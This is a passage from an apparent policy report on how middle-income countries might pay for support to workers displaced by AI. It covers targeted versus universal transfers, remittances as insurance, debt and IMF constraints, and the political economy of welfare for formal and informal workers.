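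The payments did more for households that had lost income. Gallego and colleagues found that eligible households bought substantially more food if they had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. Vera-Cossio and colleagues found that after a death in the family, income per person fell by 22% and non-food spending by 15% in households without the programme, while eligible households avoided both falls. A dollar therefore seems to help most when it goes to someone who has just had a loss, which is the hardest thing for an official to check.

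### Fifty dollars a month in the invented country

The table shows what it would cost the invented country to pay different groups $50 a month, or $600 a year.

| Who receives it | People | Yearly cost | Share of GDP | Share of tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers, moderate shock | 2 million | $1.2 billion | 0.2% | 1% |
| Displaced workers, severe shock | 10 million | $6 billion | 1% | 6% |
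| All informal workers after the moderate shock | 27 million | $16.2 billion | 2.7% | 15% |
| All adults not on a payroll after the moderate shock | 52 million | $31.2 billion | 5.2% | 29% |
| All adults | 70 million | $42 billion | 7% | 39% |

Paying only displaced workers would be cheap, even in the severe shock. The government could pay 2 million of them Brazil's $115 a month for $2.8 billion a year, though this would replace only about 7% of the formal wage each of them lost. Finding them would cost another $60 million, assuming $30 a person for staff, software and checks.

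The administrative problem is much harder. Payroll records would show which workers' contributions had stopped, but not whether those workers had since found informal work, gone abroad or started living on a spouse's salary. The records would not cover the 25 million people who already worked informally, some of whom would lose income to newcomers or to software. If a fifth of them claimed help, the government would pay another $3 billion, two and a half times the cost of paying the displaced, and officials would have no records to check the claims against.

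A universal payment avoids the question, but it costs far more. *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) analyses this choice using data from Indonesia and Peru. A rich country can pay everybody and recover the money from the better-off through income tax. Most people in poorer countries pay no income tax, so the government can't recover much. If the invented country took the $600 back from the 18 million formal workers left after the moderate shock, the net cost would still be $31.2 billion, the same as paying only adults who aren't on a payroll.

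Hanna and Olken found that targeted payments improved welfare more than universal ones on the same budget, despite many errors, because they gave poor people much larger sums. The arithmetic is similar in the severe shock. Shared among all 70 million adults, $6 billion comes to about $7 a month each, roughly what India paid. If the government instead pays $50 a month to 10 million people, but 3 million of them are not displaced workers, then 7 million displaced workers get $43 a month more than under the universal payment, and the 3 million it misses get $7 less.

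The three million excluded workers could still fairly complain that people in the same position were being treated differently. Hanna and Olken count this unequal treatment as a cost of targeting, along with the incentive to earn less, or appear to, to stay eligible. The case for a broad payment also gets stronger as the shock grows. After the moderate shock, the displaced would make up 7% of informal workers, so nearly all of a payment to all informal workers would go to people who hadn't lost a formal job. After the severe shock, the displaced would make up 29%, and many of the others would be earning less because of the extra competition.

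### What payment systems can do in 2026

Paying people is now the easier part in countries with good digital systems. Brazil launched Pix, a free instant-payment system, in November 2020, and shops soon accepted it widely. If it had existed in April 2020, fewer recipients would have needed to queue for cash. India's government still cites the pandemic payments as proof of what Jan Dhan accounts can do, most recently in the official magazine New India Samachar (2026). GIGA recommends preparing for AI job losses with digital delivery and benefits that workers can carry between jobs.

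Digital identity speeds up checks on applicants because one number for each person lets officials match records across databases. Brazil used its taxpayer number for this and required applicants to have one. India links many bank accounts to Aadhaar, a biometric identity number. But matching only combines information that agencies already hold, including the errors.

Instant payments could provide some of the missing information about informal income. A vendor whose customers pay by phone has a record of her sales, which she could agree to share with the welfare office to show that they had halved. The record would also show the government income that it might tax. In January 2025 Brazil's government withdrew a rule that extended the reporting of such payments to the tax authority, after rumours spread online that it planned to tax payments made through Pix, the country's instant payment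 system. Vendors who feared being taxed or losing a benefit could go back to cash, and falling digital sales would then be poor evidence of hardship.

AI could help most with applications and complaints. In 2020, Brazil was already using it to process emails from the public, and ran chatbots to reduce the load on its phone lines. Today's models can explain a refusal in plain language or read a photograph of a document, which might have resolved some of the cases that ended up in court. But they also make documents easier to forge, and they can't verify a claim about income that was never recorded.

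### How an AI shock would differ

During the pandemic, governments could reasonably assume that people needed help. In Londoño-Vélez and Querubín's sample, 57% of those who had worked before the pandemic had no paid work in June 2020. In the invented country, the moderate shock would displace about 4% of workers, so a payment based on the same assumption would mostly go to people who still had their usual work.

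An AI shock would also have no obvious end. Brazil planned its programme for three months and took shortcuts that suited a short programme. It fixed family records as they stood on 2 April 2020, so a family that later split up could still be treated as a single household. It closed applications in July, and only people on the original programme at the end of that year could join the next rounds. The programme ran for 16 months, and Morgandi and colleagues trace many of its problems to the belief that it would last only a few more months. Colombia kept Ingreso Solidario going until December 2022, with more than 30 payments. A programme for workers displaced by AI would need to let people join at any time and stop paying those who found good jobs.

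AI would probably cause job losses more slowly than a lockdown, so governments could survey households, open accounts and test their systems while most people were still in work, as Colombia had done by luck. Welfare offices would be open, so people without smartphones could apply in person. But a slow start also makes it easy to wait. The lockdowns gave every government a date to act, while AI layoffs might build up over many months before anyone agreed there was an emergency.

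That would also make the money harder to borrow. Brazil's Congress relaxed its fiscal rules because of the pandemic, and the government's emergency spending came to about a third of its regular budget for 2020. India funded part of its payments with loans from the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. Borrowing makes sense when incomes will recover and people will pay tax again, but if the jobs aren't coming back, the debt keeps growing. Paying 10 million displaced workers $50 a month for ten years would cost the invented country $60 billion, or 10% of one year's GDP, before interest. Lenders would want to know which tax would eventually cover it, and the severe shock would already have cut tax revenue by 15.5%.

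## Whether remittances and foreign borrowing can cushion the shock

A government that can't find enough money at home has to look abroad. Migrants send remittances without any government action, and the government can borrow from foreign investors or from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. Remittances and foreign loans have both helped countries through earlier crises, but those crises seldom threatened office jobs in rich and middle-income countries at the same time.

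### How much migrants send home

Migrants sent $728.6 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2025, 94% more than in 2016, according to a United Nations report summarised in Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026). The number of migrants from those countries grew by only 28%, so the average migrant sent more. The total was over four times official aid and exceeded foreign direct investment. Remittances are steadier than either, according to UN DESA (2025), the United Nations' economic department.

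India has received the most remittances since 2000. The table shows the five largest recipients among developing countries in 2024, with dollar figures from UNCTAD's *Economy, investment and finance*. The approximate shares are those figures divided by each country's GDP.

| | Remittances ($ billion) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| India | 137.7 | 3.5% |
| Mexico | 67.6 | 3.6% |
| Philippines | 40.3 | 8.7% |
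| Pakistan | 34.9 | 9.4% |
| China | 31.4 | 0.2% |

Smaller economies depend on remittances far more. In 2025 they were equivalent to 30% of GDP in Honduras, 28% in El Salvador and 27% in Nicaragua. In the Philippines, cash remittances reached a record $35.6 billion that year, but BusinessWorld reports in *OFW cash remittances' share to GDP hits 25-year low* (2026) that their share of the economy was the smallest in 25 years. The cash figure is lower than UNCTAD's because it leaves out some kinds of transfer. All these numbers are rough, and Clemens (2026) warns in *The Geography of Remittances* that information about remittances has got worse in recent years even as they have become more important.

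The United Nations report estimates that 220 million people abroad support 1.1 billion relatives. The remittances average about $55 a month for each relative, slightly more than the $50 a month that the invented country's government might pay displaced workers. But remittances only reach families with someone abroad. *Abundance from Abroad* (Khanna, Murathanoglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even in the Philippines, one of the world's largest senders of migrants, only 29.7% of households had income from overseas in 2018.

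### How well remittances insure families

The best-known test of whether remittances act as insurance is Dean Yang and HwaJung Choi's *Are Remittances Insurance?* (2007), which followed Philippine households between 1997 and 1998. Yang and Choi used only the income changes that local rainfall could explain, since rain in a Philippine province doesn't affect a migrant's job abroad. Other events can change income and remittances together. A farmer who leaves to work in Saudi Arabia, for example, lowers his household's local earnings and raises its remittances.

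In households with a member overseas, extra remittances replaced about 60% of lost income, and consumption showed no detectable change. Households without migrants cut their consumption when their income fell. Pajaron (2014), in *Remittances, informal loans, and assets as risk-coping mechanisms*, found weaker insurance among farm households in the rural Philippines, which protected only about 27% of their consumption with help from family and friends.

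Losing an office job is a much bigger blow than a dry season, and unlike a dry season, it may be permanent. A clerk in the invented country who moves from a $9,000 job to informal work loses $5,400 a year, and replacing 60% of that would take $3,240. A typical migrant sends $300 to $400 nine or ten times a year, or about $3,300 in all, so her brother in Dubai would have to nearly double what he sends. He might manage that for one year.

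Remittances also insure only part of the population. Suppose the invented country receives remittances worth 5% of GDP, or $30 billion a year, and three in ten displaced workers have a relative abroad. If those relatives replaced 60% of the lost income, they would send an extra $1.9 billion a year after the moderate shock, or 18% of what all displaced workers lost. After the severe shock they would have to send an extra $9.7 billion a year, raising the country's remittances by a third.

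### When the migrant's income changes too

In *International Migration, Remittances and Household Investment*, Yang also studied the opposite case, in which the shock hits the migrant. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the Philippine peso fell against most currencies, but by very different amounts. In little over a year the Saudi and Hong Kong currencies gained 52% against the peso, Japan's gained 32%, and South Korea's lost 4%. Filipino migrants had chosen their destinations before anyone expected the crisis, so its effect on their families was largely a matter of luck. Yang compared changes in outcomes between households whose migrants had better and worse luck.

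When the currency a migrant earned rose 10% against the peso, the family received 6% more pesos. It spent the gain mostly on schooling and small businesses and hardly changed its everyday consumption. A fall in migrants' earnings might therefore hurt children's education and family businesses before it affected everyday consumption, although nearly all the shocks Yang studied were gains.

Exchange rates also affect whether migrants stay abroad. Yang (2006) found that a 10% better exchange rate lowered the share of migrants who came home within 12 months by 1.4 percentage points. If the same holds in reverse, lower pay abroad would send more of them home. Their families would then lose the remittances, and the returning workers would add to the number of people looking for jobs. In one survey of people who had returned to Guatemala, 61% had been their household's main earner.

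Lasting changes in migrants' pay matter much more than temporary ones. Khanna and colleagues compared Philippine provinces up to two decades after the same exchange-rate changes, which never reversed. Some provinces had more migrants in countries whose currencies had risen. A typical-sized gain in migrant income (one standard deviation) raised a province's income from migrants by 13.9% in the long run and its domestic income per person by 6.5%. Three-quarters of the total gain came from the domestic economy, partly because more people could afford college and then qualified for better jobs abroad. If AI permanently reduced what migrants can earn, provinces could lose investment and education for years after the job losses. Graduates would lose most if the better jobs abroad were office jobs.

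The pandemic is the nearest precedent for a shock that hits at home and abroad at the same time. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Migrant Remittances in the Philippines* found that remittances stayed relatively stable, apart from a fall that came with lower incomes. The World Bank estimated at the time that remittances to low- and middle-income countries fell by less than 2% in 2020. But rich countries were paying large sums to people who had lost work, and many migrants kept working in hospitals, farms and warehouses. Neither would necessarily happen in an AI shock.

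Latin America is a more recent example of how migrants can send extra money home in an emergency for about a year, but not indefinitely. Remittances to the region rose 7.3% to a record $173.7 billion in 2025, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Remittances to Latin America and the Caribbean Ease After 2025 Surge* (2026), because migrants worried about American policy worked longer hours and sent home their savings. Growth slowed to 5.7% in early 2026 as those savings ran down.

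### Which migrants AI could displace

Most migrants do work that today's AI can't do well. The Kiel Institute's *Who is Afraid of AI?* (2026) puts construction labourers and nursing aides among the least exposed workers, and software developers and translators among the most exposed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) scores carpenters' helpers at 0.05 and dishwashers and short-order cooks at 0.04 on an exposure scale from 0 to 1. British estimates in *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) show the same pattern, with workers in skilled trades, personal services and sales at the 29th percentile of exposure on average, and senior managers and professionals at the 69th.

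Yang's survey of Filipinos working abroad in 1997 recorded their occupations. The job mix has changed since then, but the survey shows how migrants sort into occupations.

| Work abroad | Share of workers | Exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic work | 31% | Low |
| Production work | 31% | Low, though robots could replace some of it |
| Ships' officers and crew | 12% | Mostly low |
| Professional and technical work | 11% | High for programmers, lower for nurses |
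| Other services | 10% | Mostly low |
| Clerical work | 4% | High |

In 2022, 31% of foreign-born workers in the United States were in the jobs least exposed to AI and 15% were in the most exposed, according to the Pew Research Center. If migrants with office jobs earn more and send more home, their share of remittances is larger than their share of migrants. For example, if 15% of a country's migrants had office jobs and each sent three times as much as other migrants, they would send about a third of the money.

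India probably faces the largest risk of AI cutting jobs at home and remittances from abroad at the same time. Its remittances rose from $63 billion in 2016 to $151 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *Remittances to India rose 2.5 times in decade to USD 151 billion* (2026). The Reserve Bank of India's survey for 2023–24 found that the United States was the largest source, at about 28%. Many Indians there work in technology, so AI could displace programmers in both countries in the same year. Filipino families are better diversified because most of their relatives abroad work in cleaning, construction or care.

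Low exposure to AI doesn't fully protect migrants. A family in Hong Kong that loses an office salary may stop employing a domestic worker, and a laid-off clerk in Texas may apply for the care job that a migrant would have taken. No one has measured how large these effects would be in an AI shock.

### Will ageing countries want more migrants?

Demand for migrant workers could rise even as AI removes office jobs. Rich countries have more old people every year and fewer young workers to look after them, and care is among the hardest work to automate. The OECD (2025) describes migration as one way for governments to relieve labour shortages and some of the costs of ageing. *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* (2026), published by the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation, lists remittances and taxes on overseas workers among poorer countries' future sources of foreign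 currency.

Whether rich countries admit more migrants depends on their voters and ministers as much as on their number of old people. According to the OECD's 2025 figures, permanent migration to OECD countries fell by 4% in 2024 to 6.2 million people, still 15% more than in 2019. It fell by 41% in the United Kingdom and 56% in New Zealand. In 2025 Britain stopped care homes from recruiting new workers overseas, despite its ageing population and shortage of carers. If unemployment rose among British or American office workers, their governments would find it harder to admit more foreigners.

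The United States has already tightened its immigration policy. Allwork.Space's *Immigration Crackdown Is Costing U.S.-Born Workers Jobs, New Research Finds* (2026) cites research showing that at least 1.2 million foreign-born workers have left the American labour force. In the first four months of 2026, the labour force had 730,000 fewer Mexicans than a year before, but about 360,000 more people from the rest of Latin America and the Caribbean. Remittances to Mexico fell 3.9% in 2025 and then grew 2.6% in early 2026. The Inter-American Development Bank expects remittances to depend more on the number of migrants in work as other supports fade.

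Since 1 January 2026 the United States has also charged a 1% tax on remittances paid for with cash, money orders or similar instruments. Transfers from American bank accounts and cards are exempt. The tax on a $350 transfer is $3.50, which is less than the fee of about $26 for a non-digital service or $16 for a digital one. A migrant who switched from cash to a bank-funded app would therefore avoid the tax and pay a lower fee. Those without bank accounts, who include many undocumented migrants, can't easily switch. The Inter-American Development Bank has found no sign of a significant effect so far. The House of Representatives had earlier voted for a rate of 3.5%, so a later Congress might well raise the tax.

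### Why social spending falls when people need it

Governments could in principle borrow during a shock and repay later. Rich countries do this almost automatically, because unemployment benefits rise and tax revenue falls in a recession, and investors keep buying their bonds. *Dependency Revisited* (Wibbels, 2006) found that social spending in developing countries falls in recessions. Their recessions tend to be deeper, and investors withdraw just as revenue falls, so governments cut spending on the people the recession has hurt.

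Economists call spending that rises in booms and falls in recessions procyclical. Lenders are one cause. Another is that few workers in these countries are entitled to unemployment benefits, so spending doesn't rise automatically when jobs disappear. Governments also find it hard to save in good years, when ministries and voters all want a share of the extra revenue.

Later work suggests that countries can escape the pattern. In *On Graduation from Fiscal Procyclicality* (2013), Jeffrey Frankel, Carlos Végh and Guillermo Vuletin compared swings in government spending with swings in GDP from 1960 to 2009. Before 2000, spending was procyclical in the great majority of developing countries. About a third of them had escaped this by the following decade, and the researchers link the change to better institutions. Chile, for example, bases its budget on the revenue it would collect if the economy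 and the copper price were normal. The researchers looked only at total spending, so this doesn't show that social programmes were safe in those countries.

World interest rates were close to zero when middle-income governments borrowed to fund pandemic payments in 2020. If AI makes investment in rich countries more profitable, interest rates may rise everywhere, and middle-income governments would pay more to borrow even if their own finances were unchanged.

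### Lost exports, the currency and interest costs

Call-centre exports earn foreign currency as well as creating jobs. Suppose American restrictions or AI removed 420,000 Philippine contact-centre jobs, the earlier example. At about $21,000 of revenue per worker, the industry would lose almost $9 billion a year, mostly from abroad. Cash remittances would have to rise by a quarter to replace it. (The net loss would be somewhat smaller, since outsourcing firms also spend dollars on software and equipment, and foreign owners take some profit out.)

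With fewer dollars coming in, the peso would fall. Imported fuel and food would cost more, and the central bank might raise interest rates to limit inflation, which would slow an economy already losing jobs. The government would need more pesos to repay its dollar debts. A weaker peso would also help in some ways, because Filipino workers would become cheaper for foreign clients and tourists would get more for their money.

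A falling currency would also help families with relatives abroad, but it might not bring in more dollars to support the currency. Yang estimates that when foreign money rises 10% in peso value, families receive 6% more pesos. Migrants can send that amount with about 3.6% fewer dollars. Similarly, when several Latin American currencies rose against the dollar, migrants sent more dollars to protect what their families could buy.

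The table totals these costs for the invented country, assuming it owes 60% of GDP, or $360 billion. A third of the debt is in dollars, and the government has to refinance a fifth of the total each year. In the moderate shock, lenders charge 1 percentage point more and the dollar becomes 10% more expensive. In the severe shock, the increases are 3 points and 25%.

| $ billion | Moderate shock | Severe shock |
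|---|---|---|
| Lost tax, per year | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| $50 a month for displaced workers, per year | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Extra interest in the second year | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Total per year | 5.9 | 27.0 |
| Total as a share of GDP | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| One-off rise in debt from the weaker currency | 12 | 30 |

Most governments could borrow an extra 1% of GDP a year for a few years. Borrowing 4.5% a year would raise debt from 60% of GDP to nearly 90% in five years if the economy didn't grow. The cash payments are less than a quarter of the total in either case. Cancelling them would save little, but it would be easier than cutting interest payments or teachers' salaries.

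### What debt and the IMF allow in 2026

Public debt levels differ widely between countries. The IMF estimates that general government debt in 2025 was around 40% of GDP in Indonesia, 60% in the Philippines and Mexico, 80% in India and 90% in Brazil.

These debt levels are a poor guide to how much a country can borrow. Brazil owes most of its debt in its own currency, so a falling real does it less damage, but its domestic interest rates are very high. Its public sector paid interest of about 8% of GDP in 2025, twice what the emergency aid cost in 2020. Indonesia has the lowest debt of the five but also collects the least tax, and a 2003 law caps its yearly deficit at 3% of GDP. The 2025 deficit was about 2.9%. Parliament suspended the cap during the pandemic and could do so again, although investors might take a second suspension as a sign that the cap was no longer a firm limit.

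Interest is already crowding out other spending in many countries. UNCTAD's 2025 report *A World of Debt* counted 61 developing countries that spent at least a tenth of government revenue on interest in 2024. Foreign investment may not fill the gap. To and Lee, writing for the World Bank, note that it has weakened and become more concentrated while remittances have grown.

A government that can't borrow from investors at a reasonable rate can go to the IMF. Under rules set in 2024, a country can normally borrow up to twice its quota (its share of the IMF's capital) in one year. For the Philippines that is roughly $6 billion, about two-thirds of the yearly export loss in the example above. The IMF sometimes lends more, most famously to Argentina, but it may not be able to do that for every large borrower at once. If AI hit service exporters together, they would all apply in the same year.

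IMF loans also come with conditions on the budget. Sri Lanka's programme, which the IMF approved in March 2023 after the country defaulted, required a primary surplus of 2.3% of GDP, meaning that the government had to collect that much more than it spent, excluding interest. The VAT increase described earlier was partly meant to help reach this target. The programme also set a minimum for spending on cash transfers to the poor, so an IMF loan need not end social assistance. But a government that has to run a surplus can expand help for displaced workers only by raising taxes or cutting other spending.

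IMF programmes generally last three or four years, on the expectation that exports and revenue will recover. That expectation was reasonable in Sri Lanka, where tourists came back, but it would be much less so for a country whose clients could buy its main export more cheaply as software.

### Do remittances make governments worse?

In the invented country, the extra $1.9 billion that relatives might send would add only about $0.15 billion in revenue at the effective 8% tax on spending. If families spent all $30 billion of their existing remittances, the tax would bring in $2.4 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of the revenue lost in the moderate shock, but the government already collects that money before the shock. The economist Christian Ebeke found that remittances made tax revenue both higher and steadier in countries with a VAT.

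Some researchers think this easy revenue does harm. *Remittances and Institutions* (2012), by Yasser Abdih and three co-authors, models a government that can spend tax revenue on public services or keep it for itself. In the model, remittances help families pay for private schools and clinics, so they have less reason to watch what officials do with public money. Remittances also increase the taxes families pay on their spending, so officials can steal more before anyone feels the loss. Among the 111 countries in the study, those with higher remittances relative to GDP tended to have more corruption, less effective government and weaker rule of law.

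Bad government could cause remittances, rather than the reverse, because people leave badly governed countries and send money home. Abdih and his co-authors use statistical methods to correct for this, but comparing countries at a single point in time can't rule it out entirely.

In *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income* (2012), Faisal Ahmed studied 97 countries from 1975 to 2004 and found that aid and remittances helped autocratic governments stay in office. To test whether the money was the cause, he used oil prices. When oil was expensive, money flowed from oil-rich states to poorer Muslim autocracies without oil, for reasons that had nothing to do with how those countries were governed. Ahmed argues that governments respond to the money by spending less on welfare and more on rewarding supporters. His finding is about autocracies, so it doesn't apply directly to Brazil, India or the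 Philippines.

In *Remittances and Social Spending* (2015), David Doyle studied 18 Latin American democracies between 1990 and 2009 and found that social transfers were lower where remittances had grown. Surveys of individuals supported his explanation that people who receive money from abroad feel more financially secure and so are less interested in paying taxes for social insurance. Lower spending may therefore reflect what these families want rather than corruption.

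Other studies find that remittances make governments more accountable. Michael Tyburski compared Mexican states and found that corruption fell more in those that received more remittances. Abel Escribà-Folch, Covadonga Meseguer and Joseph Wright found that remittances made protest more likely in dictatorships, because families with their own money depend less on the ruling party's favours. Both sides agree that outside income makes families more independent of the state, but they disagree about what families do with that independence. That probably depends on whether the families had been relying on a party for food or on a public clinic for treatment.

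Doyle's result matters most for an AI shock in a democracy. If families with relatives abroad lost interest in unemployment insurance or a register of informal workers, a government would have less support for building either before the layoffs came. Those families would cope for a while on money from abroad, but in the Philippines the other seven in ten households would have to campaign for public help without them.

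## Why governments protect some workers and not others

If AI caused rapid job losses, the seven in ten Philippine households without income from abroad would depend on their own government's decisions. Budgets and registers limit whom politicians can help, but politicians also consider who votes, who can strike and who can bring a city to a halt. As a result, many middle-income countries protect a minority of formal workers well and offer everyone else little. Educated office workers, whom AI would probably displace first, start out in the protected group.

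### Unable or unwilling

Weak law enforcement, like low tax revenue, can mean that a government is unable to act or that it chooses not to. The political scientist Alisha Holland studies cases where these explanations predict different things. In *Forbearance*, Holland (2016) uses the title word for deliberate non-enforcement that a politician can reverse. If a city lacks police, a bigger budget should bring more enforcement, but if the mayor is unwilling to enforce the law, enforcement should depend on whose votes the mayor needs.

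Street vending, which most cities ban or restrict, helps show whether governments fail to enforce a law because they can't or because they choose not to. Holland reports in *Why all the illegal street vending* that Bogotá's police budget grew while its operations against vendors fell steeply. The fall began in 2003, when mayors started to draw most of their support from poor voters. In Lima, where each district elects its own mayor, poor districts carry out fewer operations than rich ones even though they often have more vendors. Poor districts also have less money, which could explain the difference, but Holland found the same pattern in Santiago, where a single well-trained police force covers the whole city.

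Peru's government had the money for payments in 2020 but was slow to make them, mainly because it lacked the ability to deliver them faster. Better registers would help fix that, but they would do little in a country whose politicians had decided to protect someone else.

### Welfare states built for formal workers

Haggard and Kaufman's *Towards a Political Economy of Social Policy* compares welfare systems around 1980. Latin American states gave formal workers pensions and health insurance, often topped up with public money, and mostly left out informal and rural workers. East Asian governments offered little social insurance and funded it only for their own employees, but they invested heavily in primary and secondary schools. Communist governments in Eastern Europe covered nearly everyone.

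Haggard and Kaufman trace these differences to political alliances and growth strategies. Latin American reformers who challenged the old elites in the early twentieth century needed urban unions as allies. Their coalitions usually also included some landowners, who controlled much of the rural population, so rural people got little. Governments then shielded local industry from imports, and protected firms could afford generous benefits for their workers. East Asian exporters had to keep labour cheap, so firms and governments there resisted payroll taxes.

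Both dictatorships and democracies favoured workers who were already protected. Latin America's military governments seldom extended social security to new groups, but most used the existing schemes to head off union protest.

People defend the benefits they already have. East Asian countries that democratised in the 1980s and 1990s had fast-growing economies and few existing beneficiaries to compensate, so politicians could offer new programmes. Latin American democracies inherited debt crises, organised beneficiaries and excluded groups asking for a share. An AI shock would put most governments closer to the Latin American position, because demands would rise while revenue fell.

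Such a crisis could also open an insider system to outsiders. Haggard and Kaufman found that small groups of beneficiaries had more trouble defending their privileges than large ones. In Colombia, Brazil and Venezuela, politicians had strong reasons to expand benefits even when that meant taking resources from existing beneficiaries.

### Easy and hard redistribution

From the 1990s, most Latin American governments added benefits for people outside the formal system without taking any from those inside it. Holland and Schneider (2017), in *Easy and Hard Redistribution*, call this easy redistribution because it costs little and needs only modest administrative capacity. By 2011 cash transfers reached 29 million families, nearly a quarter of the region's families, at an average cost of 0.37% of GDP. Non-contributory pensions reached about a third of elderly people and cost 0.56% of GDP, compared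 with 3.1% for traditional contributory pensions.

Hard redistribution includes unemployment insurance, housing and good public services. It costs more, needs more capable officials and often takes something away from people who already have it.

The same government could manage a moderate shock but fail to manage a severe one. In the hypothetical country, paying each displaced worker $50 a month would cost 0.2% of GDP after the moderate shock, less than the average Latin American cash transfer programme. After the severe shock it would cost 1%, nearly three times that average. Replacing half of each displaced worker's lost income would cost 0.9% of GDP after the moderate shock and 4.5% after the severe one.

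Chile's unions resisted a reform that would have taken benefits from protected workers to help less protected ones. President Ricardo Lagos, who took office in 2000, wanted to replace severance pay with public unemployment insurance, which would have helped the growing number of workers in temporary or subcontracted jobs. At the state copper company, Codelco, there were 187 permanent miners for every subcontracted worker in 1982, but by 2006 there were two subcontracted workers for every permanent one. The government showed that only 5% of Chilean workers benefited from severance pay, but the main union confederation refused any change that left those workers worse off. The governing parties had close ties to the unions and gave in.

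Chile kept severance pay and added individual unemployment savings accounts with a solidarity fund. Workers needed twelve monthly contributions to earn one month of benefit, and the scheme covered only about one in four unemployed salaried workers. Legislators had hesitated to include people with less secure contracts, partly because officials couldn't check whether an informal worker was really unemployed.

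The outsiders who stood to gain had little influence and often didn't campaign for insurance. Holland and Schneider use the term coalition hollowing for reforms that fail because few people actively want them. Workers who move between short contracts may doubt that they will ever qualify. Richer families buy private health care and schooling, so they see little reason to pay tax for public versions.

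Many voters also distrust benefits for people who don't pay payroll tax. In a 2011 survey in Bogotá, 72% of respondents agreed that targeted assistance teaches the poor to live off the state. But wealthy Brazilians were 16 percentage points more likely to support transfers when researchers told them that recipients had to keep their children in school and take them to the doctor. Voters might therefore be fairly willing to accept payments to laid-off workers, since a clerk replaced by software didn't choose to stop working.

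That clerk could still reach old age without a pension. Contributory pensions in Latin America require an average of 21 years of contributions, while many non-contributory ones go only to people with very low incomes and few assets. A clerk who lost her job after 12 years and never found another formal one might qualify for neither. The proposals for portable benefits are meant to prevent this.

### When governments extended benefits to outsiders

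In *Social Policy Expansion in Latin America*, Garay studied health care, pensions and income support in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico. She attributes the expansion of benefits since the 1990s to parties competing for the votes of people outside formal employment and to pressure from social movements. The balance of power between parties, and how far movements took part in designing a policy, affected how generous it was and how many people it covered.

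Holland and Schneider agree about elections but put less weight on movements. In their account, governments introduced most cash transfers and non-contributory pensions from above. Left-wing governments were no more likely than right-wing ones to adopt these programmes. Brazil's transfers began under a centre-right government and Mexico's under one-party rule. Parties that faced close competition or a divided government adopted the programmes sooner.

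The political scientists Matthew Carnes and Isabela Mares argue that factory closures made the remaining formal workers fear for their own jobs, which brought their interests closer to those of informal workers. This explanation would be more hopeful for an AI shock, because office layoffs could likewise bring the interests of bank clerks closer to those of street vendors.

Holland and Schneider doubt that fear of losing their jobs led insiders, the workers with formal jobs and social insurance, to support cash transfers for outsiders. Outsiders were already a majority before the factories closed, and the median transfer was only 15% of the minimum wage, too little to reassure someone with a salary. Insiders also continued to defend their own pensions and labour codes. This objection is convincing for small transfers. A clerk afraid of losing her job might support a broad benefit worth half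 her pay, but that would be politically harder to enact, and the shock would reduce the revenue needed to fund it.

### Globalization and weak labour

Between 1972 and 1995, rich countries raised spending on social security and welfare from 12% to 16% of GDP while opening their economies. Rudra, in *Globalization and the Decline of the Welfare State in Less-Developed Countries* (2002), found that the average in 53 developing countries fell from 3.2% to 2.5% over roughly the same period. Trade theory suggests that low-skilled workers in poorer countries should gain from openness, because their labour is what those countries have most of. Rudra argues that these workers couldn't turn this advantage into political influence because they are numerous, many work irregular hours, and employers can easily replace them from a large pool of unemployed people.

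Union membership is a poor guide to labour's strength where governments control the unions, so Rudra built a measure of potential labour power (PLP) from employment data:

PLP = (skilled workers / low-skilled workers) × (1 / surplus labour)

Surplus labour is the share of working-age people who are neither working, looking for work nor studying. South Korea's score was about 4, Indonesia's 1.3 and Honduras's 0.4. Rudra's main regression gives the effect on welfare spending of a 1% rise in PLP as

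1.31 − 0.163 ln T − 0.053 ln F

where T is trade and F is capital flows, both relative to GDP. More labour power raises spending, but by less in more open economies. Rudra puts the effect at 1.3% in the least open economies and 1.1% in the most open. Her calculation seems to use T and F directly instead of their logarithms. With logarithms, the effect falls by about 0.5 percentage points between those two groups, more than twice as much.

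The same trade term also implies that more trade reduced spending more in countries with higher PLP, so the regression doesn't show that openness did most harm where workers were weakest. Rudra's argument that labour's strength matters therefore rests mainly on the contrast with rich countries, where capital flows combined with labour power to raise spending. The trade result is also significant only at the 10% level, the measure of skills covers only manufacturing, and the data end in 1995, before most of the Latin American programmes for outsiders.

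AI could lower PLP directly. Suppose a quarter of a country's workers are skilled, and a tenth of those skilled workers lose their jobs and move into low-skilled work. The ratio of skilled to low-skilled workers would fall from 0.33 to 0.29, lowering PLP by 13% even if surplus labour stayed the same.

### Office workers and the informal majority

Rudra notes that unions in developing countries have usually recruited from heavy industry and the white-collar professions. Workers in these fields are fewer and harder to replace, and they make up most of the people who receive welfare benefits. If AI displaces office workers first, they may therefore be better organised than the informal workers whose incomes fall as displaced office workers join them.

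Their demands could be expensive to meet. Replacing half of the income lost by the 2 million people displaced in the invented country's moderate shock would cost $5.4 billion a year. The same sum would give each of the 27 million informal workers, including those displaced, about $17 a month. A displaced clerk earns the same $3,600 as a vendor, so the case for paying her more depends on how much she has lost. She and her former colleagues also know how to petition a ministry and talk to journalists, which would matter politically.

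The Center for Global Development argues that insiders would also fight harder over portable benefits, because each would lose something large and visible, while each member of the unorganised informal majority would gain only a little. Public employees have a further advantage, because a government can protect its own clerks by not replacing them with software, and the cost appears in the budget as ordinary salaries.

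Private office workers may be less powerful than this suggests. A bank clerk can threaten to strike while the bank needs her, but once she is laid off she loses both that threat and the workplace where she met her colleagues. Outsourced workers have a further problem, because a client in another country often makes the decisions. A government may respond quickly to strike threats before layoffs but lose interest a year later, when the same people are working in many different informal trades.

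Informal workers also organise more than the usual account implies. The dissertation *Disobedient markets* finds that they do so in nearly every major city, often with encouragement from officials. Where a city can't stop illegal trading, it may offer private benefits to traders who form associations and regulate themselves. These associations give vendors a voice, but they are more likely to bargain over who may sell on which pavement than over unemployment insurance.

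### Tolerated informality as welfare

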